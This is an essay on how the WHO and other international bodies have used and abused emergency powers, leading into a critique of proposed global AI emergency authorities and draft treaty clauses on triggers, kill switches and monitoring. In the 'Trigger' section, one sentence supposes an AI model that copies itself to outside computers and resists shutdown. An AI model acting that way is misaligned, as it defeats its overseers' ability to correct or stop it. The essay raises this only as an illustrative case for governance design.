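The new regulations cover any disease or other health risk that may spread internationally. The WHO can now use information from sources other than governments. Its Director-General decides whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern" and can declare one even if the affected country objects. The Director-General must first consult an Emergency Committee, and chooses its members from a roster of experts. The affected country may present its views to the committee but has no vote.

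A declaration allows the Director-General to issue non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as vaccination, quarantine and travel. However, *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) says that a government must justify restricting travel or trade more than the WHO recommends. The practical effects can be much larger than the legal ones, since tourists and investors may respond to a warning whatever their governments do.

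The WHO's SARS warnings in 2003 addressed travellers directly, but under the revision its recommendations go to states. Heath reads this as a modest rollback of the authority the WHO had claimed, though the public still sees the recommendations.

Each recommendation expires after three months unless the Director-General extends it, and the regulations are supposed to prevent extensions beyond about two years. This limit has been weak in practice. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than a decade later. Few people have complained, because polio remains dangerous and the measures are mild, mostly vaccination for travellers. Repeated renewals would be far more troubling in an organisation that could give orders.

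### Swine flu, 2009

The first use of the new powers brought accusations of excess. A new strain of influenza, swine flu, appeared in Mexico in March 2009, and WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared an international emergency on 25 April. On 11 June the WHO also moved to the last of the six phases in its separate pandemic plan, a full pandemic.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic occurred. The WHO's announcement of a pandemic directly activated 11 of these contracts, and governments bought large quantities of vaccine that they never used.

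The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and critics asked why the WHO had called it a pandemic. Its website had previously said that a pandemic would cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Early in May, while the outbreak was under way, staff removed that description without public discussion, so that a pandemic needed only to be widespread. The WHO also kept the names of its Emergency Committee's members secret, except for the chair's, until August 2010, after the emergency had ended. Some members turned out to have ties to pharmaceutical companies that had benefited.

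An inquiry by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found grave shortcomings in how the WHO had made its decisions. The WHO answered that it had concealed its advisers' names to protect them from lobbying. An independent review committee criticised the secrecy in 2011 but found no evidence of wrongdoing. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year, a disproportionate number of them under 65.

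Calling the emergency a fraud therefore goes too far. The WHO had to act before it knew how dangerous the virus was. But it could have explained openly that its plan was written for a deadlier influenza and did not fit this one. Heath thinks the WHO relied on the plan because fixed rules made its decisions look automatic, and that it lost this protection once people saw it changing the rules.

This abuse also differed from those that keep national rulers in office, such as postponing an election or jailing an opponent. The danger was that companies might influence a decision from which they would profit, and secrecy made that impossible to check. The WHO now publishes the names and interests of committee members at the start of an emergency. In a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe how early excesses eventually led the organisation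 to adopt principles of transparency and review.

### Ebola, 2014

Five years after swine flu, the WHO waited too long to respond to Ebola in West Africa. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in March 2014 that the outbreak was unprecedented in scale, but the WHO played down the danger and left the response largely to its Africa office and the governments concerned. Heath describes leaked messages in which someone in that office tried to warn headquarters that a stronger response was needed, while officials in Geneva urged restraint.

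On 20 July an infected passenger flew from Liberia to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. The WHO treated this as the event that made the outbreak international, though Ebola had already spread across three countries and the WHO's rules required only a risk of international spread to declare an emergency. Chan declared one on 8 August.

Lawrence Gostin and Eric Friedman argued in *Ebola* (2014) that the WHO's response had been "constantly behind", from asking for too little money to declaring the emergency late. Fewer than 1,000 people were known to have died when the declaration came, and more than 11,000 had died by the time the epidemic ended in 2016. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved. The WHO had little money and few staff to send, and the health systems of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were extremely weak. But an epidemic growing exponentially becomes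 much harder to stop with each month of delay, so the hesitation probably led to many deaths.

The criticism over swine flu may have contributed to that hesitation. According to Heath, diplomats suggested this to Reuters at the time. Heath also mentions budget cuts to the WHO's emergency units. Safeguards should take this possibility into account, because if critics punish an organisation only for false alarms, its officials will learn to wait. The remedy in the swine flu case was to disclose who was giving advice and why, which need not slow a declaration.

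### The 2024 amendments

The WHO declared an emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, a week after its advisers had first met and disagreed. Many governments did little until 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations at the time.

In June 2024 the member states added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. The Director-General decides whether to declare one. After Ebola, reformers had wanted a lower level of alert that would bring help before a full emergency, but the states did not adopt one.

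The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. The earlier version continued to apply to states that rejected them, including Italy and the United States, which had already given notice that it would leave the WHO. The US government claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns, but the organisation's recommendations remain non-binding. The episode shows that states may resist an international organisation even when it has little formal power.

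### When emergency powers become permanent

In *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014), the German lawyer Jasper Finke compares emergency measures to painkillers because they give relief without treating the cause. He warns that measures that continue beyond the emergency permanently change the legal order, which is known as the ratchet effect. The opposite is a rollback, in which an organisation has to give up or restrict the powers it took.

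Kreuder-Sonnen sets out a theory of which outcome to expect in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. Whoever gained from the new powers wants to keep them, and whoever lost wants to cut them back. Each side tries to persuade other governments and the public that the powers were proportionate or excessive. Its success depends less on its eloquence or rank than on whether events make its argument believable:

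- A crisis that still seems severe supports the claim that the powers are necessary.
- Visible success supports the claim that they work.
- Harm to widely recognised individual rights supports the claim that they cost too much.

The four cases fit this fairly well:

| Case | Sense of crisis | Visible success | Main burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council legislation | Still strong in 2004 | Hard to judge | States' freedom to refuse new laws | Ratchet |
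| Terrorism blacklist | Much weaker by 2006 to 2012 | Disputed | Individuals' right to a hearing | Partial rollback |
| SARS warnings | Fear of new diseases remained | Outbreak ended in months | Affected states' control and trade | Ratchet |
| Swine flu | Faded quickly | Unused vaccine | Public money and trust | Partial rollback |

The comparison between the first two is the best evidence for the theory. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their strength cannot explain why the Council restricted only one.

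Access to courts could also explain the result. A person on the blacklist could ask a European court to annul the measure that froze their money, but nobody had a comparable way to challenge Resolution 1540. On this view, the blacklist changed more because a court could refuse to carry it out than because of persuasion. Kreuder-Sonnen could reply that the courts also responded to the mood, since Kadi lost in 2005 and won in 2008. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If courts made the difference, an organisation's founders should ensure that the people it harms have access to one.

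The euro crisis fits the theory less well. From 2010 the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (the Troika) set conditions for emergency loans to Greece and other indebted states. They demanded cuts to minimum wages, health care and collective bargaining, and in 2015 they obtained the right to review economic bills before they went to the Greek parliament. These measures affected individual rights at least as much as the blacklist did, and they affected far more people. Yet member states changed the EU treaty to accommodate the permanent rescue fund, and the Court of Justice approved the fund in the *Pringle* case of 2012.

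Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this to the power of the lending countries and to judges' reluctance to intervene during a crisis. Both explanations are plausible, and they show that a strong rights argument can lose. The same court that helped Kadi seven years after the 2001 attacks deferred to governments while the euro was still in danger. Greece left its last loan programme in 2018, so the Troika's control was temporary, but the fund remained.

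SARS raises a different difficulty, because governments may credit an organisation with a success it did not cause. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen note that the virus was not highly contagious and that hospitals and quarantines might have contained it without travel warnings. Under this theory, an organisation can keep its powers through luck or lose them after acting reasonably on poor information.

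These cases also give no basis for estimating how often emergency powers become permanent. In a 2019 article, Kreuder-Sonnen chose the Security Council, the WHO and the EU to show that such powers exist in very different organisations, and left out the many crises in which an organisation took no new powers.

### Three objections

Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that emergency powers can let an organisation act when its members are deadlocked, and thinks the WHO's response to SARS saved lives. But he has three objections to the way organisations acquire and use these powers.

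The first is that the organisation empowers itself. In a democracy, the people or their representatives decide what powers the executive has. The Security Council made itself a legislator by its own decision. The WHO also empowered itself when it issued travel warnings in 2003. Its members then debated and adopted the new regulations, which is a much better basis for keeping the power than a series of precedents, though it does not make the warnings lawful in retrospect.

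His second objection is to informality. Without written emergency rules, an organisation tends to act secretly and outside its own law, and nobody can say when it has gone too far. One remedy is to write an emergency constitution in advance. In the collection by Heupel and colleagues, Markus Patberg doubts this would be enough for the EU, because courts often refuse to restrain the executive during a crisis. He also asks how citizens could take part in writing such a constitution. Even when courts won't intervene during the crisis, written rules have some value because they let judges and journalists identify violations later.

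The third objection is that powerful states can use the organisation for their own purposes. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks international organisations can hold emergency powers only if their strongest members consent or at least acquiesce. Resolution 1373 spread American counter-terrorism law around the world. The SARS warnings are a partial exception because they hurt China and Canada, but they were limited and did not harm the other powerful states.

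This is the most serious of the three, because formal rules can make it worse. A Chapter VII resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. A single permanent member can therefore prolong a measure it could not have passed alone. El Salvador's assembly at least had to vote every month to extend its emergency.

### Heath's proposals for accountability

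Heath starts from the problem that scientific evidence alone cannot settle policy decisions, which is more acute in organisations run by specialists. An epidemiologist can estimate how fast a virus will spread, but whether that justifies closing borders also depends on how much unemployment or loss of freedom people should accept. If specialists present such a decision as purely scientific, scientists can object that the evidence did not require it, and the public can object that nobody elected the people who made it.

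The problem arises when an organisation decides whether there is an emergency, whom to consult and what to do. Heath proposes a principle for each decision.

"Managed decentralisation" concerns the declaration of an emergency. National governments would lead, with help from international networks of laboratories and health workers, until an outbreak overwhelmed them. The WHO would convene its Emergency Committee much earlier, before anyone knew whether there was an emergency, to examine publicly how well the national response was working. This would have helped with Ebola. But it would require the committee to announce that a member state was failing, which the WHO has often been reluctant to do.

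"Epistemic openness" means choosing advisers whose expertise covers the consequences of the decision. If a recommendation will affect trade and human rights, the committee should include people who understand those subjects. The public should also be able to comment on the appointments. The WHO took a small step in this direction in 2014, when it added a bioethicist as an adviser on Ebola. Heath admits that a broader committee may produce confusing advice.

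Under the third principle, "forced dissent", Heath wants procedures that bring disagreements into the open, because a committee whose members never disagree is little use as a check. The Director-General has to publish the committee's report alongside the decision, so both have an incentive to agree and avoid embarrassment. Heath found that they had always taken the same position in public.

Heath takes seriously Vermeule's objection that flexible legal standards give way in a crisis, but thinks it applies less to procedural rules. A rule about who must be consulted or what must be published is harder to evade unnoticed. This is a good reason to rely on procedure, but an organisation can follow every step and still make a bad decision. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest a stronger check, in which one body declares the emergency and another chooses the measures. The WHO's rules give both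 decisions to the Director-General.

In July 2022 the WHO showed that open disagreement need not cause delay. Its Emergency Committee split over whether the spread of mpox, a viral disease, was an international emergency, with nine members against declaring one and six in favour. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway, two days after the committee met, and made the split public.

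## Proposals for a global AI emergency authority and how each could be abused

No international organisation can declare an AI emergency or order a company to stop training a system. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres did not ask for a power to halt development.

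Two other initiatives are similarly modest. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. France leads the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

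### Four designs

Researchers and campaigners have gone much further. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to governments meeting at that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would have a "kill switch". Once officials detected a danger, regulators would tell the developer, or the firm supplying its computing power, to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would rehearse this, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but this did not happen.

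The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans at every mental task until it is safe. The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some models had exceeded four or five times over by 2025. It also bans clusters of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities.

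The treaty would impose a standing ban, possibly lasting decades. Its emergency power in the narrow sense belongs to the Director-General of its technical body, who can change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

A third design, multi-sovereign deterrence, spreads the power to halt AI development among states. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI at a few guarded sites and develop AI there. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the chips against the organisation's wishes. The sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a single state could bomb them.

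In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider a binding agreement on the most advanced AI close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry and China cannot accept inspections that would expose its models. They want governments to draft treaties now and adopt them when a crisis changes minds, but they do not propose a new authority. Their example is a 2016 amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a draft had been ready for years.

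| Design | Who decides | What they can order | Limits it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | The consortium, world leaders and national regulators | A stop to training; withdrawal of a model | "Democratic oversight", but no time limit or review of a halt |
| Draft treaty (2025) | The United States and China by consensus; the Director-General for 30 days | Limits on training and research; surrender of chips; sanctions | Force only as a last resort; no annexation or regime change |
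| Multi-sovereign deterrence | The organisation, a minority of members or, in extreme cases, one state | A pause; loss of access to models and chips | The organisation may use advanced AI only for listed purposes |
| Prepared agreements (2026) | Each government, once an agreed trigger occurs | Urgent disclosure of data; temporary restrictions on operations | Judicial limits, transparency and democratic accountability |

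### A halt that exempts whoever declares it

Suppose an authority stops all large training runs except its own, because somebody has to learn how to control such systems. Researchers elsewhere lose their work, and many of the best join the authority. After a few years its systems are far ahead of everyone else's. The authority also decides whether the danger has passed, and it loses its monopoly if it says yes.

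MAGIC is the most exposed to this, because it would set the cap and only it could train systems above it. Miotti and Wasil answer that a single project could study safety without racing anyone, and that it would employ scientists from every member country. They also consider it more democratic than leaving such decisions to companies. These are reasons to have a public laboratory, but they don't explain why the laboratory should decide what everyone else may build.

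The draft treaty applies the same cap to the United States and China as to other members, but it lets people keep using existing models, so a halt would preserve the lead of whoever had the best ones. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence agencies, and the technical body must give both governments everything it learns. That should help American and Chinese officials catch each other cheating, but it would not help a third country if both governments cheated and neither complained.

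### Control of the chips and models

An authority that confiscates chips or a dangerous model might keep them for research instead of destroying them. If it then supplies AI to governments, their hospitals and armies may come to depend on that supply. The authority can then silence a government that criticizes it by threatening to cut off the supply.

Under multi-sovereign deterrence, the organisation would hold most of the computing power and run the most advanced models from the start. It would penalise a state first by restricting its access to the best models, and eventually by reducing its access to computing power in general. As a check, the plan would let states switch the system off. But a state that depends on the models would harm itself by doing so, and only a few states could bomb a distant site. The plan's author accepts that concerns about centralised power would remain, but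 argues that unrestrained competition would concentrate power more dangerously.

The draft treaty also concentrates control of chips. The Council can require a country that breaks the rules to give up hardware. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either place its large clusters under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. The article on the use of force permits members to seize chips but does not specify who keeps them, though its ban on "resource extraction" might apply. The treaty is stricter about models, since no government gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees.

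### Monitoring that outlasts the crisis

The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials enforce its ban on dangerous research by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but the monitoring could extend to people in neighbouring fields. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

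Such monitoring would tend to grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the authority would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same control over what people could build. Inspectors would then need to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider this undesirable, and partly for this reason they propose banning research into better methods, but enforcing that ban would itself require monitoring more people.

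The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems, but add that leaders may also want to solve unemployment or the concentration of power first. El Salvador's government also found new reasons to extend its emergency after killings had fallen. Even a decade without an AI disaster would not settle whether the halt was still needed, because officials could say the halt had prevented one.

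Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course carries more of that risk. They point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and a researcher's home state could supervise interviews. Their draft also protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum. These protections are valuable but mainly cover people who reveal forbidden AI work, and the reports go to the coalition or a member government. Someone who saw officials using the monitoring against dissidents might have to report it to the government responsible.

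Multi-sovereign deterrence goes further, because the organisation would monitor all interactions between AI systems and the outside world. Taken literally, that includes every question a member of the public asks a chatbot.

### A great power that steers the authority

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would appoint the Director-General, set and fund the budget, and decide who had broken the rules. They could amend the treaty for all members by agreeing between themselves. Other members could make recommendations, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without these two countries, that a small council can act quickly, and that the council could admit more members later.

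The rivalry between the two countries is a check on new rules, since neither could impose one alone, but it does not prevent either from keeping an old rule in place. The Director-General's emergency changes lapse unless both countries approve them, while the main ban continues until both agree to relax it. Either country could therefore prolong the ban indefinitely, as a permanent member of the Security Council can prolong a resolution that has no end date.

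The rules on force are more dangerous. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. A member with "credible evidence" of such an attempt may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware before the Council has considered the case. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state the action's purpose and the conditions for ending it. These limits resemble the strict necessity test in human rights law, but the attacker is the first to judge whether it has met them. The Council reviews the action afterwards, presumably by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

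A group of allies could also steer an authority. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate regulation and restrict adversaries' access to advanced chips. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group cannot easily inspect AI outside its borders, and that other countries would be expected to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan wants a broader body, working with the United Nations, to be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. Broader membership would make the body more legitimate, but would also give a say to governments that abuse emergency powers at home.

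Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams from allied countries because these countries already trust one another enough to share intelligence. They acknowledge that crisis responses can entrench the exclusion of poorer countries, and recommend regional crisis centres and shared monitoring facilities that those countries could use.

### National leaders who cite the declaration

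A national leader could exploit a global emergency declaration without having played any part in it. The leader might issue a decree to comply with the declaration, under which police search data centres, including one that hosts an opposition newspaper, and detain several computer scientists. If a court asked why this was necessary, the government's lawyers could cite the country's international obligations. Governments used the Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorism against domestic opponents in much the same way.

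The leader would not even have to invent a danger, just as Hungary's government did not invent the war it cited for unrelated decrees.

The plan from Wilkinson and colleagues is the most open to abuse, because one event could activate crisis powers in many countries at once. They foresee this and insist on judicial limits and "a strict regime of transparency". The automatic trigger is also a partial safeguard, since a leader cannot choose when the powers begin if someone independent decides whether the conditions have been met. But judicial limits depend on national judges to enforce them, and Turkey's Constitutional Court refused to review emergency decrees after 2016.

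The draft treaty could be abused in a similar way. It requires every member to have an agency that punishes forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. A government could accuse an inconvenient scientist of such research, and outsiders would struggle to check the charge if the evidence were secret. Scher and colleagues respond only in general terms, saying that governments could probably add safeguards wherever the treaty expanded their powers.

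### The case for having no central authority

People living under an abusive national emergency can sometimes get help from abroad. Four governments brought a case against the Greek officers, and European judges annulled the EU measure that had frozen Yassin Kadi's money. People harmed by a global authority would have far fewer outside governments and courts to appeal to. If a great power or the authority's own officials captured it, other governments might lack both the computing power to resist and their own AI systems to check its claims. Its mistakes would also be global, because an unnecessary halt would delay useful medical systems everywhere.

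Emergency powers have also been most dangerous during political conflict, and the United States and China are rivals in AI. Each would have reason to see an emergency declaration as a move against it, and to use one against the other.

The alternative is for individual countries to hold smaller powers to stop AI. At the November summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. allAfrica reported that she wants this to be a condition of buying the models. Larger countries could block companies on their territory from releasing dangerous models, as Amodei proposes. A leader who abused such a power would harm one country, and voters and companies elsewhere could compare the results.

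This is a good argument against giving one body control of the world's AI, though it is less convincing as a complete plan for an emergency. Barbados could stop its own residents from using a model, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in another country or prevent someone abroad from using the model to attack a Barbadian bank or design a virus.

### The case for creating one

If a crisis came before any authority existed, companies would probably act first. Companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A company might shut down a dangerous model responsibly, or hide the danger to protect its share price, and outsiders might not know which it had done. In September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according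 to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that month that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A pause by one country might not last either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, companies elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A government that feared losing its lead would have a strong reason to resume.

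Governments might also use force. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, including air strikes by the United States and Israel in June 2025 and the Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly built by the same two countries. A government alarmed by a rival's AI project could do the same without any AI treaty. The draft treaty would at least require the attacker to state its aims and stop once the threat was gone. But members would also promise not to retaliate against attacks that met the treaty's conditions, which could make such attacks more likely.

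Wilkinson and colleagues use the coronavirus pandemic as their main example of the danger of improvising in an emergency. Despite the WHO's declaration, governments responded in very different ways and competed for vaccines. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and the estimates of excess deaths cited in the paper range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Better coordination would presumably have saved some of these lives, though nobody knows how many. But the WHO already had emergency rules, so an AI authority that governments could ignore might do no better.

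In response to the fear of concentrated power, Scher and colleagues also argue that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument applies only if those people can control what they build, which Scher and colleagues doubt. If they can, even an imperfect authority that prevented this outcome could reduce the concentration of power.

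The case for some shared power to order a halt is stronger than the case for none, because frightened governments and companies would otherwise act alone, under fewer rules. But this argument supports a much smaller body than most of the designs describe. Several countries can stop training at the same time and check on one another without an authority that runs its own AI laboratory, takes custody of the world's chips or tracks researchers for decades.

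A treaty drafted in advance and adopted in a crisis might create such a body without requiring a permanent institution before then. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to weaken vetoes, which would help the treaty pass but would also make it harder for a worried minority to insist on limits missing from the draft.

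## Drafting safeguards for a global AI emergency authority

The model clause below sets out limits that governments could write into a treaty before a crisis. Its eight paragraphs follow the order in which an authority would act. All its numbers are illustrative.

### What carries over from derogation law

Most of the derogation procedure carries over to a global AI emergency authority. The authority should have to declare an emergency publicly, tell every member what it has ordered and why, and return to normal as soon as it can. The requirement of strict necessity also carries over, and would apply to each order as well as to the declaration.

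Derogation law only limits powers that a government already has. A new international body has no police, courts or legislature, so its founders must also decide which powers to give it.

The authority's orders would apply mainly to companies and states. A company that stops a training run loses time and money, and compensation can make up for that far better than for months in prison. However, only individuals and states can use the Covenant's complaints procedures, and only against a state, so companies and governments would need somewhere else to challenge the authority's orders.

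The European Court leaves governments a margin of appreciation because they are closest to events. An international authority would often know less than the company or government it was giving orders to, so reviewers would have less reason to defer to it.

Secrecy is a harder problem here than in most derogation cases. A government can usually release its evidence about a coup plot once the danger has passed, but instructions for making a virus may never be safe to publish.

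An AI emergency would also leave courts less time to act. The European Court took years to decide most of the Turkish cases, while someone can copy an AI model to another country within hours. The Human Rights Committee lets a state adjust how its courts work during an emergency, as long as people still have an effective remedy. An effective remedy in an AI emergency would require judges who can meet the same day and examine secret evidence.

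### The trigger

The simplest trigger is a numerical threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses one for its standing ban, and an inspector with the right records can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system. A limit on training also misses dangers from a model already in use.

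Governments could instead agree on a list of events, like the "red lines" for unacceptable risks that Chatham House recommends. A list makes it harder for a leader to invent a new kind of emergency. But its drafters cannot foresee every danger, and somebody still has to decide whether a listed event has happened.

A general standard, such as the Security Council's "threat to the peace", covers unforeseen emergencies but is the easiest kind to abuse. The draft treaty lets its technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This standard is almost as loose, because someone will find almost any new system worrisome.

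A list and a general standard can work together. A listed event would oblige the authority to meet within hours, which guards against the kind of delay that occurred over Ebola. The authority would gain emergency powers only if the facts also met a strict standard:

> **1. Trigger.** The authority may declare an emergency only if an AI system, or a discovery made with one, is causing or about to cause mass casualties or the collapse of essential services in more than one country. The developer and the governments concerned must also be unable or unwilling to stop the danger in time by ordinary means. Evidence from at least two sources independent of each other must support both findings.

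People will disagree most about whether a system that has not yet harmed anyone can justify an emergency. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so waiting for visible harm could be fatal. People who share that view will find this trigger too narrow. But if a general fear of future systems were enough to trigger an emergency, it could start immediately and last indefinitely.

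Requiring evidence about a particular system is a reasonable middle course. A model that had copied itself to outside computers and was resisting attempts to shut it down could meet the standard before anyone was hurt. A lasting limit on all large training runs is a different kind of rule, which governments should debate in normal times.

### Who proposes and who decides

The WHO's Director-General both declares an emergency and chooses the measures. This is fast, but it means a government or company has only one person to win over. A council of governments is harder to capture, but it is slower, and rivals on it will vote partly out of self-interest. Requiring a technical finding from a director before a council can declare an emergency helps with both capture and self-interested voting, because the director gains less from exaggerating a threat and the council cannot act on politics alone.

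The finding should come from people who can test the system. Chatham House suggests giving national AI safety institutes this kind of authority, partly because they already have agreements with leading developers. But the institutes answer to their own governments, so experts from at least three countries should have to sign the finding.

The director's independence also depends on the terms of appointment. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once and can recall the director at any time. A director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the United States and China. A single longer term, with removal only for misconduct, would be safer.

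Even a willing council may need a day or two to meet. Three of its members, drawn by lot each month, could be on call to approve a three-day order. Suppose that five of the council's 15 members belong to one alliance. If all three on call had to agree, the alliance could approve an order by itself only about 2 per cent of the time, when it held all three places, but it could block one about 74 per cent of the time, when it held at least one place. If two votes were enough, it could do either about 24 per cent of the time. Two votes is the better rule, because blocking an order might allow a disaster, while a mistaken order would lapse after three days.

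Another way to save time is to let an order take effect unless members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. This rule suits inspections because they burden an honest state very little. If the same rule applied to an order to halt AI activity, those harmed by the order would have to assemble a large majority to stop it.

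> **2. Decision.** The director proposes a declaration, supported by a technical finding signed by experts from at least three countries. Two of the three council members on call may approve it for up to 72 hours. After that, the full council decides. If any five council members ask for a technical finding, the director must publish one within 24 hours.

The last sentence is there because a director could also abuse the position by doing nothing, for example to protect a company based in the director's own country.

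### What the authority may order

International organisations have stretched mandates much narrower than "all necessary measures", the kind of phrase drafters often prefer because nobody knows what a future crisis will require. According to E-International Relations, the European Central Bank became a lender of last resort to governments during the euro crisis and demanded budget conditions in return. In the Security Council's 2004 debates, supporters of its new legislative role dismissed concerns about the UN Charter's limits as "legal niceties".

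A closed list of powers prevents this kind of growth, but the authority may one day lack a power it needs. Members could add powers by amending the treaty, but only when no emergency is in force, because fear makes broad powers look reasonable.

> **3. Permitted orders.** The authority may order a developer, a computing provider or a government to:
> - give inspectors specified information about a system;
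> - pause a named training run or type of run;
> - suspend a named model or one of its functions;
> - disconnect a named facility from outside networks;
> - preserve a system and its records as evidence;
> - withhold instructions that would let others cause the same harm.
>
> It must choose the least restrictive order that would work. A request it makes during an emergency counts as an order.

The rule on requests stops the authority from avoiding votes and review by asking companies informally, because a company that depends on officials for licences or contracts can rarely refuse them.

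Which order the authority issues matters because shutting down a model can itself do damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if several major AI providers failed at once, the systems that depend on them could collapse, including banking, health care and food distribution. An authority that switched off those providers could cause the same collapse. Chatham House distinguishes a kill switch, which shuts a system down or pauses it, from a circuit breaker, which activates only when a model produces a particular kind of dangerous output. If a circuit breaker can stop a model from designing viruses, the authority has no good reason to cut off hospitals that use the model. Developers would have to build such controls in advance, and the authority would have to rehearse using them.

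### What no emergency permits

Some acts should be banned outright rather than judged case by case, because they would be very useful to a ruler but would not help against a dangerous AI system.

> **4. Prohibited acts.** No declaration permits the authority or any government to:
> - postpone an election or extend a term of office;
> - censor reporting or debate;
> - use, copy or transfer a system it has paused or seized, or exploit what it learns from that system;
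> - exempt itself, its own laboratories or a council member from an order that applies to others.

The authority has no power over elections, so the first prohibition is aimed at national leaders who might cite a global declaration at home. It gives their courts and opponents a text to quote against them.

The ban on censorship is compatible with the power to keep dangerous instructions secret, because that power covers only technical details held by a developer. A newspaper could still report that a model had designed a virus and that the company had hidden it.

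The ban on using seized systems also affects inspections. The draft treaty rightly forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility, but it lets the technical body demand copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Over the years, the body would accumulate copies of everyone's systems. Inspectors could instead examine the models on site without taking copies.

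Exemptions are the most difficult of the four. Someone may have to run a dangerous system to learn how to make it safe, so the draft treaty lets its technical body authorise exceptions, even above the general limit, for safety evaluations and other work the Director-General considers safe. Either council member could veto an exception, but if both governments wanted one, they could use it to continue work they had forbidden to everyone else.

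A total ban on exemptions would be simpler to enforce, but it could delay the repair that would end the emergency. The clause could instead allow researchers from several countries to study the affected system where it is, provided that they do not make it more capable and that all members receive the safety findings.

### Reasons and review

The authority should publish its evidence by default so that others can check its work. Publishing all of it may help an attacker, so the authority could withhold some, but it should have to justify each omission to someone outside.

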